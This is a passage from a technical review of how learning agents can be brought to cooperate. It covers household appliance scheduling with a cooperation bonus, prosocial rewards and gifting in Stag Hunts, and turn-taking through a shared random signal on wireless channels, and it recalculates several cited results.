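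In *The overlooked price feedback*, Hirth (2026) simulated 100 German households, half of them with a car that charges when electricity is cheapest. Peak load, measured as the average load in the busiest 1% of hours and adjusted for the electricity that the cars add, rose by 260% with fixed prices and by 5% when prices responded to demand across the country. With home batteries instead of cars, the peak rose by 83% with fixed prices and fell by 6% with responsive ones.

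Prices in the scheduling game also respond to demand, but the two households still collide because moving to another time is inconvenient. A car parked all night can charge at 1 a.m. or 4 a.m. with no loss to its owner, so a small price difference is enough to spread out the charging. By contrast, the inconvenience to a household that moves in the scheduling game outweighs its own saving on electricity, and the household gets no credit through the price for what its neighbour saves. Responsive prices can therefore prevent many of the new peaks that fixed cheap hours create, but the turn-taking problem remains for appliances whose timing matters to people.

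Responsive prices also work only if someone anticipates the response. Retail customers usually see prices fixed for the coming day, so the retailer has to predict how they will react. In the battery study, Hirth describes how this can go wrong when many batteries are identical. If one hour is slightly cheaper, they all charge in that hour. Once retailers expect this, that hour becomes the most expensive and the batteries all move to another, so charging keeps jumping between hours and never settles. The simulations avoid the problem by computing the equilibrium directly, which shows that a smooth pattern exists but not that households and retailers would learn to reach it.

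A national price also responds too weakly when cars cluster in a few neighbourhoods. In the car simulation, when only a quarter of local grids had the cars, at the same density in each, the local peak rose by about three quarters even with responsive prices. The battery study lists a British trial of 708 home batteries with a tariff that was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. The trial produced a new peak at 2 a.m., about 40% higher than the evening peak before the batteries.

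## Households with the bonus among households without it

The simulations so far gave the bonus to every household or to none. If households choose their own scheduling agents, some agents will learn with the bonus and others without it. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* calls an agent entry resilient if a household is no worse off when it alone adopts the agent. The paper then states a stronger version, in which adopting the agent is advantageous whether or not the others do.

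To test this, the researchers ran the two-population model again with *p* = 0.5. One population, the adopters, learned from costs that included a bonus of *Ω* = 100, while the non-adopters learned from ordinary costs. At the end of learning, both populations had lower costs than if nobody cooperated. When *δ* was low, the non-adopters gained more because adopters were more likely to move first. The researchers call this a form of free-riding on cooperation that the adopters started, but still conclude that adopters are not structurally penalised.

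### How the two sides split the saving

The paper plots these costs without giving the numbers, but they can be calculated from its cost matrix. The household that moves first (APA) pays (1 + *p*)/(1 + *δ*) per day, and the one that reciprocates (PPA) pays *δ* times as much. The table assumes that the adopter always moves first. Without cooperation, each household would pay 1.

| *δ* | Adopter's cost | Non-adopter's cost | Adopter's share of the saving |
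|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.993 | 0.507 | 1.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.769 | 0.731 | 46% |

The two costs add up to 1.5 for any *δ*, so the pair saves 0.5 per day. At *δ* = 0.51, nearly all of this saving goes to the non-adopter, because the adopter bears the inconvenience on the first day and there is a 49% chance that the game ends before its neighbour's turn.

One-sided adoption also works only if *p* is below *δ*. Otherwise, a non-adopter that faces APA does better by always staying (PPP) than by taking its turn. Reciprocation then dies out, the adopters eventually stop moving, and both sides lose 1 again. Turn-taking at very low *δ* therefore requires both sides to have the bonus.

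The stronger form of entry resilience fails even when *p* is below *δ*. If both households adopt the bonus, each is equally likely to move first, so each has an expected cost of 0.75. Choosing whether to adopt is then also a game. If two households without the bonus never cooperate, these are the costs at *δ* = 0.51, with the row household's cost first.

| | Other adopts | Other doesn't adopt |
|---|---|---|
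| **Adopt** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.993, 0.507 |
| **Don't adopt** | 0.507, 0.993 | 1, 1 |

A household gains slightly by adopting if its neighbour has not adopted, but does much better by not adopting if its neighbour has. Game theorists call this a snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck behind the same snowdrift. Each prefers to let the other shovel, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck.

If households met at random and switched to whichever choice cost less, adoption would settle at about 2.6% of households. At *δ* = 0.95, the same calculation gives about 92%. That figure is probably too high, because patient households sometimes learn to take turns without a bonus and then have less to gain from adopting it. According to the paper, wider adoption should increase the benefits for everybody. Total cost does fall as more households adopt, but when households are impatient, free-riding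 removes most of the reason to adopt.

### What an adopter pays before its neighbours respond

The claim that adopters are not penalised applies to costs after learning has finished, and an adopter's cost can stay above 1 for a long time before then. Against a PPP household, an APA household has a daily cost of 1.245 at *δ* = 0.51 and 1.025 at *δ* = 0.95. The second figure is lower because the one wasted move is spread over about twenty days instead of two.

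If every neighbour played PPP, the agent would never receive the bonus and would learn to stay too. But with a bonus this large, about one reciprocating neighbour in 200 is enough to keep the agent moving first. If one in 20 reciprocates, the agent's owner loses 1.23 per day at *δ* = 0.51, compared with 1 if the agent stayed.

At *δ* = 0.51 the neighbours have little reason to start taking turns, since PPA saves them only 0.003 per day against an adopter. If all the adopters play APA and the non-adopters start out evenly divided between PPP and PPA, the adopters' cost is initially about 1.12 and the non-adopters' about 0.51. Under the replicator equation, the adopters' cost falls below 1 only after more than 97% of the non-adopters have switched to PPA. The savings after that point are so small that breaking even overall takes the adopters about seven times as long as reaching that point.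 With *δ* = 0.95 and the same starting mixture, the adopters' cost is 0.90 from the beginning.

Real early adopters would probably wait even longer for others to reciprocate. In the simulation, non-adopters meet only households with the bonus, but in a city with few adopters, they would mostly meet other non-adopters. If only 5% of households adopt the bonus first, the pressure on non-adopters to reciprocate is a twentieth as strong, and the change takes twenty times as long.

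### What would protect an adopter

In the learning experiments, requiring an agent's own cost to be below its moving average gives little protection at first. With one appliance per household, the average starts at $1,500, so a household meets the requirement even after two days without cooperation, which cost it $1,000.

Suppose an adopter in the two-household example delays its appliance by ten hours on both days, and its neighbour never moves. The adopter pays $1,100, and its cost of cooperation is $100. Its bonus is about 136, compared with 94 for taking turns. The agent can therefore earn more by giving way every day than by alternating, until its average falls to $1,100 and the bonus stops. A fixed benchmark, such as what the household paid before it adopted the agent, would prevent this.

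A smaller bonus would also limit the owner's losses. At *δ* = 0.51, an agent with *Ω* = 100 keeps moving first even when this costs its owner up to 0.24 per day more than staying. With *Ω* = 0.5, the limit is 0.12. The owner could also set a maximum loss, after which the agent returns to minimising ordinary costs until it sees its neighbours reciprocate.

With more than two households, however, total demand doesn't reveal who moved, so the agent can't reserve its cooperation for those who return it.

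### Other models with fixed agents

The adopters in the electricity model learn, while most studies of mixed populations add agents with fixed behaviour. *Facilitating cooperation in human-agent hybrid populations through autonomous agents* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2023) models people who learn by replicator dynamics and agents that cooperate with a fixed probability. Everyone plays one-shot games with randomly chosen partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents changed how fast people learned but not the outcome, because defection earns more against any partner.

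In a Stag Hunt, agents that always cooperate can remove the bad equilibrium. With Guo and colleagues' payoffs, cooperating is the better choice if more than a third of partners cooperate, so one agent for every two people is enough to lead the people to cooperate from any starting point. If the threshold were 3/4, as in the standard example, this would take three agents per person.

In their snowdrift game, adding agents that always defect makes more people cooperate but leaves them no better off. With a payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation, 1.2 for a lone defector, 0.5 for a lone cooperator and 0 for mutual defection, about 71% of people cooperate when there are no agents. Adding 0.4 agents per person that always defect raises this to 100%. But the agents then make up 29% of the population, so the overall share of cooperators is still 71%, and each person still earns 0.86. Conversely, once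 there are 2.5 agents per person that always cooperate, all the people defect. The choice whether to adopt the electricity bonus is also a snowdrift game, so households have the same reason to leave cooperation to others.

These outcomes depend on how people learn. When people could also copy the agents, and payoffs only weakly influenced whom they copied, cooperative agents increased cooperation in all three games.

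Larger groups can show a similar trade-off. In *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games*, Dong, Guo and colleagues find that having a minority of players who always cooperate makes it easier to reach cooperation in a Stag Hunt with many players, but lowers the level of cooperation at equilibrium. *The art of compensation* finds that in groups that face a high collective risk, highly cooperative artificial agents can erode cooperation among the members who adapt.

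Fixed agents can also affect the Prisoner's Dilemma when people interact only with their neighbours in a network. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems to steer cooperation*, placed bots at random in a network of 800 nodes with four neighbours each. Some bots rewarded cooperators and punished defectors, while neutral bots gave both a payoff of zero. Cooperation was highest when bots occupied 40% to 50% of the nodes.

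The paper's formulas also give the smallest share of bots needed for cooperators to become the majority in the long run. With the costs and benefits used in these simulations, that share is about 5% for bots that reciprocate and 17% for neutral ones. Neutral bots help by reducing contact between cooperators and defectors, but too many also keep cooperators apart. The model leaves out the cost of cooperation to the bots, whereas a household bears a cost whenever its agent reschedules an appliance.

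An uneven split of the benefits can itself weaken reciprocity. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* uses evolutionary game theory and agent-based models without bots, and finds that cooperation declines as one side gains power over the other in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game. Guo and Shen (2025), cited in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, find that power asymmetry can reverse the effect of bots on cooperation. The electricity simulations give both households the same appliance and inconvenience, so they don't test whether entry resilience survives differences between households.

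### How people respond

The non-adopters in the electricity model are learners who minimise their average cost, and people may judge turn-taking differently. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) models people with prospect theory, in which a loss counts for more than an equal gain. With the typical parameter values it lists, a gain of *x* has a value of *x*<sup>0.88</sup> and a loss of *x* has a value of −2.25*x*<sup>0.88</sup>.

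Suppose a household judges each day against the usual cost of 1. At *p* = 0.5, taking turns brings a gain of 1 on one day and a loss of 0.5 on the next. The household values these at 1 and −1.22, so it would see turn-taking as a net loss even though it lowers the average cost. It would agree to take turns only if *p* were below about 0.4.

Experiments suggest that people respond to a partner's strategy when they can see it. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, participants played repeatedly with one pre-programmed partner. Their odds of cooperating were 2.5 times as high with a partner that copied their last move as with one that chose at random. Relative to the same random partner, the odds were 2.3 times as high with a partner that always cooperated and 0.56 times as high with one that always defected.

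The response was much weaker when people saw only a group total, which is closer to what households see. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people and one bot in each group. In each of ten rounds, every member could contribute up to 100 tokens to a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the previous round's average.

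People's contributions depended mainly on what the group and they themselves had contributed in the previous round. The bot's strategy made little or no difference, and telling people that the fourth player was an AI changed average contributions by less than 5 tokens. The strategy result is less reliable than the label result. The 236 participants formed only about 79 groups, or about 13 for each combination of label and strategy, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of strategy. Still, an adopter that tries to teach its neighbours to take turns through total demand alone can't count on them to notice.

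Bots can also change who interacts with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) ran a public-goods game with 1,024 people in 64 networks. When bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% during the game. Such intervention protects cooperators by separating them from people who exploit them, but households on the same grid can't choose whose demand affects their price.

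## The Stag Hunt: rewarding agents for what the other player earns

Household agents can learn about their neighbours' costs only through total demand and prices. When agents can see each other's payoffs, the designer has a simpler option, which is to count the other player's payoff in each agent's reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer studied this for pairs of independent learners. Their agents learn from

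$$U_i = (1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j,$$

where *R<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's own payoff, *R<sub>j</sub>* is its partner's, and *α* is the agent's level of prosociality. A selfish agent has *α* = 0. At *α* = 1/2, both payoffs count equally, so the agent in effect maximises their sum.

### From 3/4 to 3/8

In the standard Stag Hunt, the sums of the two payoffs are as follows.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
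|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 8 | 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 6 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) and hunting hare is worth 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*). Hunting stag is better when *p* is above 3/8, compared with 3/4 for a selfish agent.

An agent that maximises the sum still loses 3 by hunting stag alone, because the total falls from 6 to 3. When its partner hunts stag, a selfish agent gains 1 by joining, because it gets 4 instead of 3. An agent that maximises the sum gains 5, because staying away would also leave its partner with nothing. A fixed bonus for hunting stag would have to be 1.5 to lower the threshold by the same amount.

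The region of starting beliefs that reliably leads to stag grows from 1/16 to 25/64 of the square, or from about 6% to 39%. The region that reliably leads to hare shrinks from 9/16 to 9/64.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove a more general result. Let *a* be the payoff when both players take the risky action, *d* the payoff when both play safe, *c* the payoff of a player who takes the risk alone, and *b* that of the partner who played safe. They call a game with *a* > *b* ≥ *d* > *c* a generalized Stag Hunt. In such a game the threshold is

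$$p^* = \frac{(d-c)-\alpha(b-c)}{a+d-b-c}.$$

Because *b* is larger than *c*, more prosociality always lowers the threshold and enlarges the basin of the better equilibrium. At *α* = 1/2, the threshold is below 1/2 in every game of this class, however large the penalty for taking the risk alone. So if untrained agents maximise the sum and take the risky action about half the time, they already have reason to take it more often.

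The theorem also identifies a level of prosociality, (*d* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*), at which the risky action is at least as good as the safe one whatever the partner does. The paper's main text puts this level strictly below 1, which is true only if *b* is larger than *d*. In the standard Stag Hunt both are 3, so the level is exactly 1. A version of the proof in the appendix allows this case. In that game, an agent that gives any weight to its own payoff can therefore still end up hunting hare. The prosocial reward leaves both equilibria in place, so, like a small fixed bonus, it can be temporary.

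### When only one agent is prosocial

A designer often controls only one of the two agents. If that agent maximises the sum of both rewards and its partner is selfish, their thresholds are 3/8 and 3/4. The pair is certain to settle on stag from 5/32 (16%) of the square of starting beliefs, and on hare from 9/32 (28%). In most of the remaining area, the prosocial agent hunts stag at first and its partner doesn't. Each round of this raises the partner's belief and lowers the prosocial agent's. The pair settles on stag if the partner's belief passes 3/4 before the prosocial agent's drops below 3/8.

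To test this with reinforcement learners, Peysakhovich and Lerer used a Stag Hunt in which each player earns 2 for hunting together, 1 for the safe option and −*g* for hunting alone. They trained 100 pairs of policy-gradient agents in each setting for 2,000 rounds, with a 5% chance of a random action in every round. A larger penalty *g* made joint hunting less likely. Pairs with one prosocial agent reached joint hunting more often than selfish pairs did.

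An owner who cares only about its own agent's earnings can therefore still gain by making that agent prosocial. This works only if the partner can learn, since hunting alone is a loss against a partner that never changes. It also depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the introduction, an agent that maximises the sum of both players' earnings always cooperates. A selfish partner learns to defect, and the prosocial agent earns 0 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

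Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly keep *α* at or below 1/2 because an agent with a higher *α* may give up more than its partner gains.

### Stag Hunts on a grid

In most real tasks, cooperation takes a sequence of actions. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore trained neural networks in three games where two agents move around a 5-by-5 grid.

- In the Markov Stag Hunt, a plant gives 1 point to the agent that reaches it. Two agents that step on the stag together get 5 points each, and an agent that does so alone loses *g* points.
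- In Harvest, a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. Waiting is risky because the other agent may pick the plant early.
- In Escalation, both agents get 1 point each time they step onto a marked square together. If one of them breaks the streak, the game ends and the other loses a multiple of the streak's length.

Training lasted 200,000 episodes in the first two games and 500,000 in Escalation. In all three, making one agent prosocial raised that agent's own payoff from the game. The effect was weakest in the Markov Stag Hunt. The researchers plot learning curves but don't list final payoffs, so the results support the direction of the effect better than its exact size. A shorter version of the paper adds a variant of the video game Pong, which the agents learned from raw pixels, and reports the same pattern.

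The payoffs help explain why prosociality worked well in Harvest. An agent that maximises the sum of both players' rewards values a young plant at 1 and a mature plant at 4, whoever picks it. Losing a young plant to an impatient partner is no worse than picking it first, so most of the risk in waiting disappears. In the Markov Stag Hunt, the penalty for hunting alone is still a loss to the pair. But Escalation has a similar penalty, and prosociality had a strong effect there, so the payoffs can't be the whole explanation.

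In Harvest, the basins also depend on more than payoffs. Changing how long plants stay young while keeping their average lifespan fixed left the payoffs of both equilibria unchanged but affected how often the agents learned to wait. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute this to a change in the share of possible policies that amount to waiting, which makes cooperation easier or harder to discover.

### Gifts between selfish agents

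Another approach leaves the agents selfish but lets them give some of their reward to each other. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)*, first studied such gifts among agents that share a resource, and found that gifting could greatly improve learning. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, applied the idea to the Stag Hunt.

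In this version of the Stag Hunt, each agent chooses whether to hunt or forage and, at the same time, whether to give away a fixed amount, usually 10. The giver loses what the other player receives, so the total stays the same. Agents who hunt together get 2 each, and an agent who forages gets 1. A lone hunter gets −2, −6 or −10, which the researchers call low, medium and high risk. Without gifts, hunting is the better choice only if the other player hunts with a probability above 3/4, 7/8 or 11/12, respectively.

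An agent earns more by keeping a gift than by giving it, whatever the other agents do. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that adding gifts to a one-shot game creates no new equilibrium in pure strategies (strategies without randomisation), and that nobody gives at the existing equilibria. Gifts can therefore matter only during learning. In the experiments, agents that gave gifts at the start of training had often stopped by the end.

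The researchers describe a gift as a way to reduce the partner's risk, but in a one-shot game the partner receives the gift whatever it does. At medium risk, a gift of 10 gives a lone hunter 4 instead of −6, but it also gives a forager 11 instead of 1, so foraging is still better by 7 and the threshold remains 7/8.

The basin changes because of how the agents unlearn giving. A policy-gradient learner strengthens an action according to how often it takes that action and how far the action's payoff exceeds the learner's average payoff. Giving lowers that average, so the payoffs of the two actions without a gift exceed it by more, and the learner strengthens the more common of the two more.

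Suppose two identical agents in the medium-risk game start by hunting 80% of the time and attach a gift to half of their choices. Without gifts, they would drift toward foraging, because 80% is below the 7/8 threshold. With gifts, the gradient pushes their rate of hunting past 7/8 before they stop giving, and they settle on hunting. Gifts also strengthen foraging when agents forage more often than they hunt, but selfish agents that start that way would end up foraging anyway.

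Wang and colleagues computed the basins from exact gradients and found that gifting enlarged the basin of joint hunting at all three risk levels, and that larger gifts enlarged it more. They then trained deep Q-networks, Q-learners that store their estimates in a neural network. The table below gives the share of runs that converged to joint hunting.

| Stag Hunt | Without gifting | With gifting |
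|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| High risk | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium risk, three players | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Medium risk, four players | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Medium risk, repeated ten times | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifting helped most where the risk was high and slightly reduced convergence on hunting where it was low. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder, which favours foraging. With gifts, convergence was near 20% in all three two-player one-shot games, although their thresholds differ. One possible reason is that a Q-learner credits a gift to whatever it did in that round, so occasional gifts of 10 can hide the difference in payoff between hunting and foraging.

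In the repeated game, each agent sees the other's last action, so it can reserve gifts for a partner that has just hunted. Gifts can then reward hunting directly, but they may also create new equilibria in which an agent cooperates only if it receives gifts.

### Risk aversion can decide the outcome

The learning rule can also select an equilibrium without gifts or changes to the payoffs. In the grid-based Stag Hunt in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, a player who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the other player does. A player who hunts stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises its average payoff therefore has a threshold of 1/2, meaning that it hunts stag if it thinks the other player will do so with probability above 1/2.

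The paper models risk aversion by giving bad outcomes extra weight. One of its measures values an uncertain payoff *u* at

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\tau u}\right],$$

where 𝔼 denotes the average and a larger *τ* means more risk aversion. Hare pays 2 for certain, so stag is better only if *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−2*τ*</sup>). The threshold is close to 1/2 when *τ* is near 0 and about 0.88 when *τ* is 1. A risk-averse agent thus needs much more trust in its partner for the same payoffs.

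In the experiment, agents collected hare near the starting points or stag in the corners of a 9-by-9 grid, then met to receive their payoffs. Training lasted 5,000 episodes and ended in the split mentioned in the introduction, with team returns near 20 for the hare hunters and near 60 for the stag hunters.

In the experiments, smaller values of *τ* count as more risk-averse, the reverse of the definition above. The experiments' labels for the learners are probably correct, since the risk-neutral learners in the same experiment also settled on stag. The result comes from a single training seed, so it shows that risk aversion can decide the outcome but not how reliably it does so.

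Agents that settle on hare are less affected by unreliable partners. When the researchers made a partner repeat one fixed action part of the time, hare-hunting agents kept most of their undisturbed return, while stag-hunting agents lost much of theirs. But stag pairs start from a higher return, so a pair that loses half of its 60 still earns more than a hare pair that loses nothing.

A prosocial reward could offset much of this caution. If each agent in this game learned from the average of both payoffs, its threshold at *τ* = 1 would fall from 0.88 to about 0.40. Neither group of researchers tested the combination.

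### Private payoffs and agents with different owners

The main objection to prosocial rewards is that a designer often can't see the other agents' payoffs and has no authority to change their goals. A company may treat its agent's earnings as a trade secret, and a household may not want to reveal when it is at home. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* cites privacy and self-interest as problems for methods that share information between agents. It also warns that people can exploit a central scheduler by giving it false information. A household could similarly exaggerate its dislike of waiting to get a prosocial neighbour to do all the waiting.

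Peysakhovich and Lerer's result for a single prosocial agent answers part of this objection, because nobody has to order an owner to adopt a reward that increases its own agent's earnings. But the agent must still observe its partner's payoffs.

Gifting avoids that requirement, because an agent can give without knowing what the other earns, and each agent still maximises its own reward. But the environment has to offer gifting as an action, and the agents need a reward they can transfer. Owners also have a reason to disable gifting in their own agents, which would then keep their own reward and still receive gifts from others. If agents learn with real money, the cost of gifts matters too, since a gift of 10 is five times the most that an agent can earn from the game itself. Even with gifting, about four in five of the two-player runs failed to reach joint hunting.

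*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) considers contracts in which agents commit to hand over fixed proportions of their future rewards, so the amount transferred can depend on what the recipient does. If two players in the standard Stag Hunt each hand over half of what they earn, both receive the average of the two payoffs. Their threshold is then 3/8, the same as with *α* = 1/2, although both are still selfish. A player who leaves the other to hunt stag alone now keeps only half of its own 3 and receives nothing from the other player. The method requires binding agreements and a currency that all players value equally. Each player must also be able to check what the other earned, so the method doesn't work where payoffs must stay private.

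## Wireless channels: taking turns by a shared random number

A public signal works without access to a partner's payoffs or a transferable reward. In *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, Cigler and Faltings (2013) use a random number unrelated to radio to help radio transmitters share channels. The transmitters keep their ordinary payoffs and learn for themselves what to do in response to each number.

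In the simplest case, two agents share one channel. If both transmit at once, both messages fail and each agent receives a penalty of *c*. The row agent's payoff comes first.

| | Other stays quiet | Other transmits |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay quiet** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Transmit** | 1, 0 | −*c*, −*c* |

As in the household game, the agents do best when they do different things. In two of the three Nash equilibria, one agent always transmits and the other never does, which wastes no capacity but gives all of it to one agent. In the third, each agent transmits with probability 1/(1 + *c*). (The paper gives this as the probability of staying quiet, which is correct only if *c* is 1.) This equilibrium is fair, but collisions and silences reduce both agents' average earnings to 0.

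A device like the traffic light in the introduction could choose one agent at random each time, but somebody would have to program it with the assignment. Cigler and Faltings instead use what they call a "stupid" signal, such as a clock, a radio broadcast or the decimals of a share price, and let the agents learn the assignment.

### The learning rule

The general problem has *N* agents and *C* channels, with at least as many agents as channels. In each round, every agent sees the same integer, drawn at random from *K* possible values. Each agent keeps a private table with one entry per value. The entry is either a channel number or 0, which means staying quiet. The agents don't need to know how many others there are, and they follow these steps:

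1. At the start, an agent fills every entry with a randomly chosen channel.
2. When a value comes up, the agent looks up its entry and transmits on that channel. If the entry is 0, it listens to a randomly chosen channel instead.
3. After a successful transmission, it keeps the entry. After a collision, it changes the entry to 0 with probability *p*.
4. If it listened and the channel was free, it enters that channel in its table. If the channel was busy, the entry stays 0.

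Only the entry for the current value can change, so the agents in effect learn *K* separate games. Once an agent is the only one holding a channel for some value, it keeps that channel, because it never collides and the others always find it busy.

Suppose two agents share one channel, the signal is 0 or 1, and *p* is 1/2. Both agents start by transmitting at both values, so they collide when 0 first comes up. With probability 1/2, exactly one of them gives up, and the other wins that value. With probability 1/4, neither gives up, and they collide again the next time 0 comes up. With probability 1/4, both give up, hear a free channel the next time 0 comes up, and then go back to transmitting at that value. On average, a value must come up 2.5 times before one agent wins it, and both values have a winner after about 7.6 rounds.

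If each agent wins one value, they take turns at random, and each earns 1/2 per round on average. Neither gains by changing its table, because transmitting at the other's value causes a collision and staying quiet at its own value gives up a payoff of 1. But half the time, the same agent wins both values and the other never transmits.

### Fairness takes more values and more time

Each value is a separate contest with equal chances, so with more values the shares even out. With ten values, the chance that one of the two agents wins all of them is only 1 in 512. Cigler and Faltings measure fairness with the Jain index, which divides the square of an agent's average number of wins by the average of the squared number. It equals 1 when all agents have equal shares. For this learning rule, the index is

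$$J = \frac{CK}{CK + N - C}.$$

With two agents and one channel, this gives an index of 2/3 with two values and 0.91 with ten. Larger groups may need many more values. For 64 agents, an index above 0.9 takes more than 567 values with one channel but only ten with 32 channels.

Cigler and Faltings prove that the expected number of rounds until every value has a settled allocation is at most of the order

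$$(K\log K + 2K)\,\frac{C}{1-p}\left[C + \frac{1}{p}\log N\right] + 1.$$

The number of agents appears only as a logarithm because each collision removes, on average, a share *p* of the agents competing for a channel. With *p* = 1/2, about six collisions reduce 64 competitors to one. Sometimes the last few all give up at once and have to start again, but the chance of reaching exactly one competitor before that happens is above 1 − *p*. The factor that contains *K* accounts for the time it takes every value of the shared random number to come up often enough. In simulations with 64 agents and 32 channels, learning time grew roughly in proportion to *K*.

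More values also make the system slower to recover from disruptions. In simulations with 32 agents and one channel, agents sometimes lost their tables and started again. With 32 values, the group did no better than agents transmitting at random once each agent's chance of restarting reached about 1 in 1,000 per round. With 160 values, a chance of about 1 in 10,000 was enough to have the same effect.

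The fairness formula assumes that all agents start together. In another simulation with one channel, three quarters of the agents joined one at a time after the earlier ones had settled. When newcomers tried to transmit at every value of the shared random number, the last quarter to arrive got about 4.5 times the throughput of the first quarter. When newcomers started more cautiously, based on how many agents were already present, the last quarter got only about a fifth as much as the first.

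Errors in the signal did less damage. Throughput fell noticeably only when each agent misread the number about one time in ten. Cigler and Faltings also cite Wang, Wu, Hamdi and Ni (2011), who implemented the approach in a real wireless network, using the transmitted data as the signal. Their implementation achieved two to three times the throughput of ALOHA, a protocol in which devices transmit at random.

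However, a selfish agent has no reason to follow the rule, even though the final allocation is an equilibrium. An agent that never gives up after a collision eventually wins every value. In the two-agent example, it has two collisions per value on average, no more than if it had followed the rule, and then has the channel to itself. Cigler and Faltings assume that agents will cooperate, and leave selfish agents to a separate paper in which using a channel has a cost. The method as described therefore suits a network whose designer controls the software on every device.

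### Ordinary regret and swap regret

The learning rule gives each signal value its own table entry, so the agents can't overlook the signal. A neural network receives the signal as one input among many and may learn to ignore it. As with the coin in the Stag Hunt, all the agents ignoring the signal is also an equilibrium, because a signal that the others ignore doesn't help an agent predict what they will do.

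One way to describe when agents have reason to follow signals is through regret. Ordinary regret, as in the introduction, uses one fixed action as the benchmark for all rounds. Swap regret considers each action separately, and asks what the agent would have gained by replacing it with another action only in the rounds in which it was played:

$$\mathrm{SwapReg}_i(T)=\sum_{a}\max_{a'}\sum_{t:\,a_i^t=a}\left[u_i(a',a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a,a_{-i}^t)\right]$$

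Garrido-Merchán illustrates the difference between ordinary regret and swap regret with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose two players always show the same symbol as each other, and each symbol appears a third of the time. Both earn 0, and any fixed symbol would also have earned 0, so neither has ordinary regret. But a player who had replaced rock with paper, paper with scissors, and scissors with rock would have won every round, so its swap regret is 1 per round.

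If the actions are recommendations, an agent with no swap regret had no reason to disobey any of them after seeing it. Having no ordinary regret only means that obeying was at least as good as ignoring the recommendations and always taking the same action.

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) gives a rule that makes such regrets vanish when every agent uses it. After each round, an agent calculates how much more it would have earned by playing each alternative every time it chose the action it has just played. It switches to an alternative with a probability proportional to this gain, and otherwise repeats its last action. If all agents do this, the frequencies of their joint actions converge with probability 1 to the set of correlated equilibria. This requires no mediator, because the agents' shared history of play can correlate their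 actions.

Agents need some chance of repeating an action. Otherwise, two agents in a simple coordination game that start with mismatched actions could both switch every round and never match.

The agents may never settle on one correlated equilibrium, and if they do, it may be a poor one. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, including those in which the same agent always holds the channel. When Cigler and Faltings ran Hart and Mas-Colell's rule and another swap-regret method on the channel problem, every run ended in an efficient allocation that permanently shut some agents out. Agents with low swap regret have no reason to disobey a signal, but they don't necessarily use one.

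### A student experiment with recommendations

*Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation* (Sampat, 2026), a student dissertation from the University of Warwick, tested whether neural networks would follow a mediator's recommendations. Sampat trained pairs of networks on a stream of coordination games with two actions per player. Each network saw the payoffs and a private recommendation. Sampat counted a game as a success if both networks changed their behaviour when the recommendation changed and gave the recommended action the highest probability.

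Networks trained to minimise ordinary regret played the same action whatever the mediator recommended, and their success rate was 0%. Enlarging the signal's share of the input didn't help, and neither did combining the signal with the payoffs in a way meant to stop the networks from ignoring it. Training first on games in which obedience was especially profitable raised the success rate to 43%. With a loss that Sampat calls obedience or swap regret, the success rate on new games averaged 79% across 100 tests.

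This result is weaker evidence for swap regret than it seems. Garrido-Merchán shows that correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are the same in games with two actions per player, so the difference between swap and ordinary regret can't explain the result. Two networks that always play the same Nash equilibrium also have no swap regret, even if they ignore the mediator.

Sampat's loss also differs from ordinary regret in that it measures what a player would gain by departing from the recommended action, even if the player actually chose another. The loss therefore specifies which action the signal should lead to. As the formula is written, a player's own choice doesn't affect their loss, so it can fall only if their partner's behaviour makes the recommendation worth following.

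This could also explain why the success rate stopped rising at around 79% even though the loss was already zero at the first checkpoint. A recommendation can be worth following even if the partner follows it only some of the time. In one sample game, a network played the recommended action with a probability of about 0.8 for one recommendation and 0.6 for the other.

The experiment doesn't test turn-taking either. By the dissertation's formal definition, the mediator always recommends the pair of actions with the highest total payoff, so the same agent would always get the better role.

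### Rewarding agents for using the signal

An earlier method rewards agents for responding to the signal without specifying the response. In *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019) give all members of a team the same random vector at the start of each episode. They also add a term to the agents' training objective based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A second network predicts the random vector from the agents' internal activity, and the objective improves when the prediction error is small, so the term works like an intrinsic reward.

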